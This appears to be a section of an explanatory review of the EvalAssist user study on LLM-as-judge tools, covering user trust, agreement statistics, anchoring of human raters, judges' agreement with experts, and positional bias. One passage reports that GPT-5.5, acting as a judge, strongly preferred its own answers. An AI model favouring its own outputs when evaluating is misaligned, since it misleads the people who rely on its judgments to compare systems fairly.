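### Reasons for trust and distrust

Participants who trusted the judge often mentioned that it agreed with them. Participant 5 wrote after the HR task, "Assessment aligned with my own." Others mentioned good experiences with a particular model or found the explanations coherent. Participant 10, a research scientist, did not fully trust the judge at first when it evaluated the summaries, "but the explanations helped".

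Participant 9, a Distinguished Engineer, trusted the judge for nearly the opposite reason to Participant 5. The judge had found gaps in a quick assessment of the HR answers, and Participant 9 considered it "more accurate than me on my own faithfulness metric".

Participants distrusted a judge mainly when it seemed to apply standards other than theirs. Participant 4 found the pairwise judge of the emails "opinionated" and complained that it "didn't enforce my criteria". The explanations showed where the judge fell short, but several rewrites of the criterion didn't fix the problems. Explanations can lower trust as well as raise it, and lower trust is appropriate when a judge doesn't follow its instructions.

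The AI Alliance states more generally, in its announcement of the open-source release, that users trusted models more when they could inspect the reasoning. In this experiment, the evidence for that claim is comments like Participant 10's. Every participant had access to explanations, so the team could not compare trust with and without them. The closest comparison is between direct assessment, where explanations were visible, and pairwise comparison, where they were hidden. Participants found the visible explanations more helpful but did not report significantly more trust.

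The AI Alliance also writes that explanations helped "calibrate" trust. Calibrated trust is high when the judge is right and low when it is wrong, so measuring it requires knowing which answers were right.

### How often participants and the judge agreed

Participants' agreement with the judge at the end of a task run differed only marginally between tasks (F(2, 28) = 2.73, p = 0.08). The main difference was between the HR answers, which the paper calls "Q&A", and the emails (mean difference = −0.633, p = 0.08). The paper's other follow-up comparisons subtract the alphabetically earlier condition from the later one. If this one does too, the negative value means that participants agreed with the judge more often about emails than about HR answers.

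That would be a little surprising, since inclusiveness is more a matter of opinion than faithfulness to a document is. Perhaps participants could adapt their definition of "inclusive" until the judge's answers seemed reasonable, but couldn't do the same with the fixed text of the HR document. But the p-value was 0.08, so the difference may be due to chance.

Both versions of the paper conclude that agreement was stronger with direct assessment, but their results sections don't support this. The only difference in agreement they report is the marginal one between tasks.

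Raw agreement rates would be hard to compare between the strategies because chance agreement is more likely in direct assessment. If a user and a judge each answered "Yes" or "No" to four outputs by tossing a coin, they would agree on two of them on average, but if they each ranked the four outputs at random, an average of only one output would have the same rank in both lists.

### Three ways to end a disagreement

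When participants disagreed with the judge, they could rewrite the criterion, switch to another judge model, or change their own expected result. Ashktorab and colleagues report that some people changed their expected result midway through an evaluation, especially after reading the judge's explanations, which often convinced them that the judge was right.

| What the user changes | Effect on agreement | Effect on how new outputs are judged |
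|---|---|---|
| The criterion | May rise or fall | The same model follows different instructions |
| The judge model | May rise or fall | A different model follows the same instructions |
| The expected result, to match the judge | Always rises | None |

The user and the judge agreed on three of the four summaries (75%) of the Vivien Leigh article and differed only on the longest, which the user had accepted. If the user reads the judge's explanation and changes that "Yes" to "No", agreement rises to 100%. The judge's answers haven't changed, though, and it will evaluate later summaries just as it would have before.

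Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, makes the problem clearer. Its formula is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Before the change, *p*ₒ is 0.75. The judge always answers "No" and the user does so three-quarters of the time, so *p*ₑ is 1 × 0.75 + 0 × 0.25 = 0.75, and kappa is 0. After the change, *p*ₒ and *p*ₑ are both 1, so kappa becomes 0 divided by 0. It is undefined because two raters who reject everything provide no evidence that either can recognise a good summary. The tool would still show agreement on every row.

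### Did the judge correct people or sway them?

A user who changes an expected result to match the judge may be correcting their own mistake. Participant 9 had assessed the HR answers quickly, and a judge that compares each sentence with the document could easily detect a claim that a hurried reader missed. In that case, the higher agreement after the change would be justified.

The judge may also have led people to give up a reasonable opinion. In the Vivien Leigh example, it described the longest summary as not concise. That would persuade someone who wanted brevity, but it gave someone who cared only about coverage no reason to change their answer.

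The study cannot distinguish between these two readings because it had no independent correct answers. For the HR task, the team could have asked experts to check each answer against the document beforehand. For the emails, where no answer key is possible, they could have asked some participants to reconsider their ratings without seeing the judge's, to see how many would have changed their minds anyway. In their conference slides, Ashktorab and colleagues credit explanations and bias warnings with "better human-AI alignment", which fits either reading.

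Other research shows that an LLM's suggestions can sway people. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a preregistered experiment with 410 online workers, who made more than 7,000 annotations. The main task was to label 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Some people worked without help, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted in the form. Five people labelled each excerpt in each condition.

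People who saw GPT-4's suggestions adopted them often enough to change the overall distribution of labels significantly. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because they didn't fail attention checks significantly more often than people without suggestions. They felt more confident but didn't work faster, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 for those without. Having to rate the suggestions may explain the extra time.

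Schroeder's team then treated the assisted labels as the correct answers and scored the models against them. The models' scores rose significantly, although their own labels had not changed. This is the same effect as in the four-summary example, and here a control group made it possible to detect.

The comparison with EvalAssist is imperfect because Schroeder's workers saw the suggestions before they had formed an opinion, whereas EvalAssist users could enter their own answers first. Practitioners may also resist a model's suggestion more than online workers do, though EvalAssist's explanations gave them arguments as well as an answer.

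The University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* calls the general problem anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first answer one sees. It cites a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues, in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually agreed with it even when it was wrong. People can avoid this by grading before they see the assessment, but then they have no support in a tedious task and may interpret the criteria differently. The article also warns against feeding anchored corrections back into the judge. This is a risk for tools such as MetricMate, which add users' corrections to the judge's prompt.

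EvalAssist could reduce the problem by saving each user's first answers and showing the judge's agreement with both the first and the revised ones. In the Vivien Leigh example, it would report 75% and 100%, and a colleague could see that agreement rose because the user revised their answers to match the judge's.

### How closely newer judges match experts

The judges in the EvalAssist study date from 2023 and 2024. A user who disagrees with a newer judge has more reason to consider that it may be right, at least where answers can be checked. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. On JudgeBench, where an answer is objectively correct or not, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.875 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.841. Mixtral 8x22B, a larger relative of one of the EvalAssist judges, reached 0.271.

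The same models differed much less on MT-Bench, where experts choose the better of two answers. The judges agreed with the experts on 79% to 85% of comparisons, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. That correction explains only part of the gap, since 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70 when there are two equally common verdicts. The percentages leave out comparisons that the experts called a tie, and those ties probably explain much of the rest.

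Experts also disagree with one another, which limits how closely any judge can match them. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), GPT-5.4 reached a kappa of 0.40 with the majority vote of human raters, and 0.48 with an added one-sentence instruction to judge more conservatively. Pairs of human experts averaged 0.724.

On a harder task in *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared pairs of AI-written research reports, with five people judging each of 10 pairs. GPT-5.5 matched an individual expert's choice 68% of the time, more often than two experts matched each other (58%). With only 50 human judgments, the 95% confidence interval for the model's figure is 54% to 80%.

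In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), AI judges and medical specialists generally chose the same system as best but ranked the others differently. Agreement between their rankings was measured with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. It averaged 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8, and −0.200 for GPT-5.5, which showed a strong preference for its own answers.

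Average scores can hide disagreements too. *BenGER* (2026) compared an AI judge with people who graded solutions to German legal problems without knowing who had written them. The judge's average grade was within 0.01 points of theirs. But its grades for whether a solution reached the correct result correlated with theirs at 0.76 for solutions written by people and 0.62 for those written by language models. AI judges mostly assess model-written text, so the lower figure matters more to EvalAssist's users.

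*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) offers a parallel to Participant 4's complaint about an opinionated judge. Three Thai bar examiners and 26 AI judges graded the same 15 exam answers. The people and the models agreed where the rubric prescribed how to grade, but one examiner read it differently from the other two where it left room for interpretation. The models overwhelmingly followed the majority, and none reproduced the minority reading, whatever their size, price or developer.

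Switching judges may do little for a user whose definition of "inclusive" is unusual but legitimate. Several models might reject the same email because they share a preference, and the user could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. It is safer to write the unusual definition into the criterion and check whether the judge follows it.

### Positional bias warnings

The tool's check for positional bias, which repeats each judgment with the options in a different order, found inconsistent answers in 35% of evaluations. The rate for individual judgments may have been much lower, because one evaluation of four outputs contains four ratings or six comparisons. If one inconsistent judgment was enough to count the whole evaluation as inconsistent, and inconsistencies occurred independently, a rate of about 10% per rating or 7% per comparison would produce the 35%.

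Participants found the bias indicator more helpful when it had detected bias (t(28) = 2.98). Neither the task nor the judgment strategy significantly affected these ratings. The paper reports a p-value of 0.003, which is one-sided; the two-sided value is about 0.006. The 28 degrees of freedom imply 30 data points, although participants completed 90 surveys. If the team used two averages for each of the 15 people, a paired test would have been more appropriate.

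Participant 2, a research intern, simplified and rephrased the criterion in response to one warning, and took another as a sign that the wording might need work before running the judge on the whole dataset. Participant 10 glanced at the indicator, saw no warning and moved on.

A missing warning is only weak reassurance, because a judge can give the same wrong answer in both orders. In direct assessment, the check also becomes less thorough as the user adds answer options, because EvalAssist tries only two orders. That covers every order of "Yes" and "No", but four options have 24 possible orders. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) used a more thorough method, rotating the options so that each score appeared equally often in every position. For a five-point scale, that takes 10 judgments per output.

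Newer judges are not always less biased. Norman and colleagues showed each judge pairs of answers in both orders and measured how far one position's share of wins was from 50%.

| Judge | Release | Departure from 50%, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 3.8 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | April 2024 | 5.8 |
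| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 8.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 19.2 |

Running the same prompt again does not reveal positional bias, because a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent. When Norman and colleagues repeated their tests, Qwen 3 8B scored above 0.95 for consistency, even though it had the strongest positional bias of all 21 judges.

The bias also depends on the texts. Claude Haiku 4.5 departed from an even split by only 4.1 points in Norman's test. But *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on SummEval, which supplied the article summaries for the EvalAssist study, and found 908 cases where its judgment depended on the order. It favoured whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such cases and a much weaker preference for the summary in second place.

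One possible reason is that order matters more when the texts differ in some distracting way. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges that compared two identical plain answers declared a tie every time. Order began to affect their choices when one answer contained what looked like citations.
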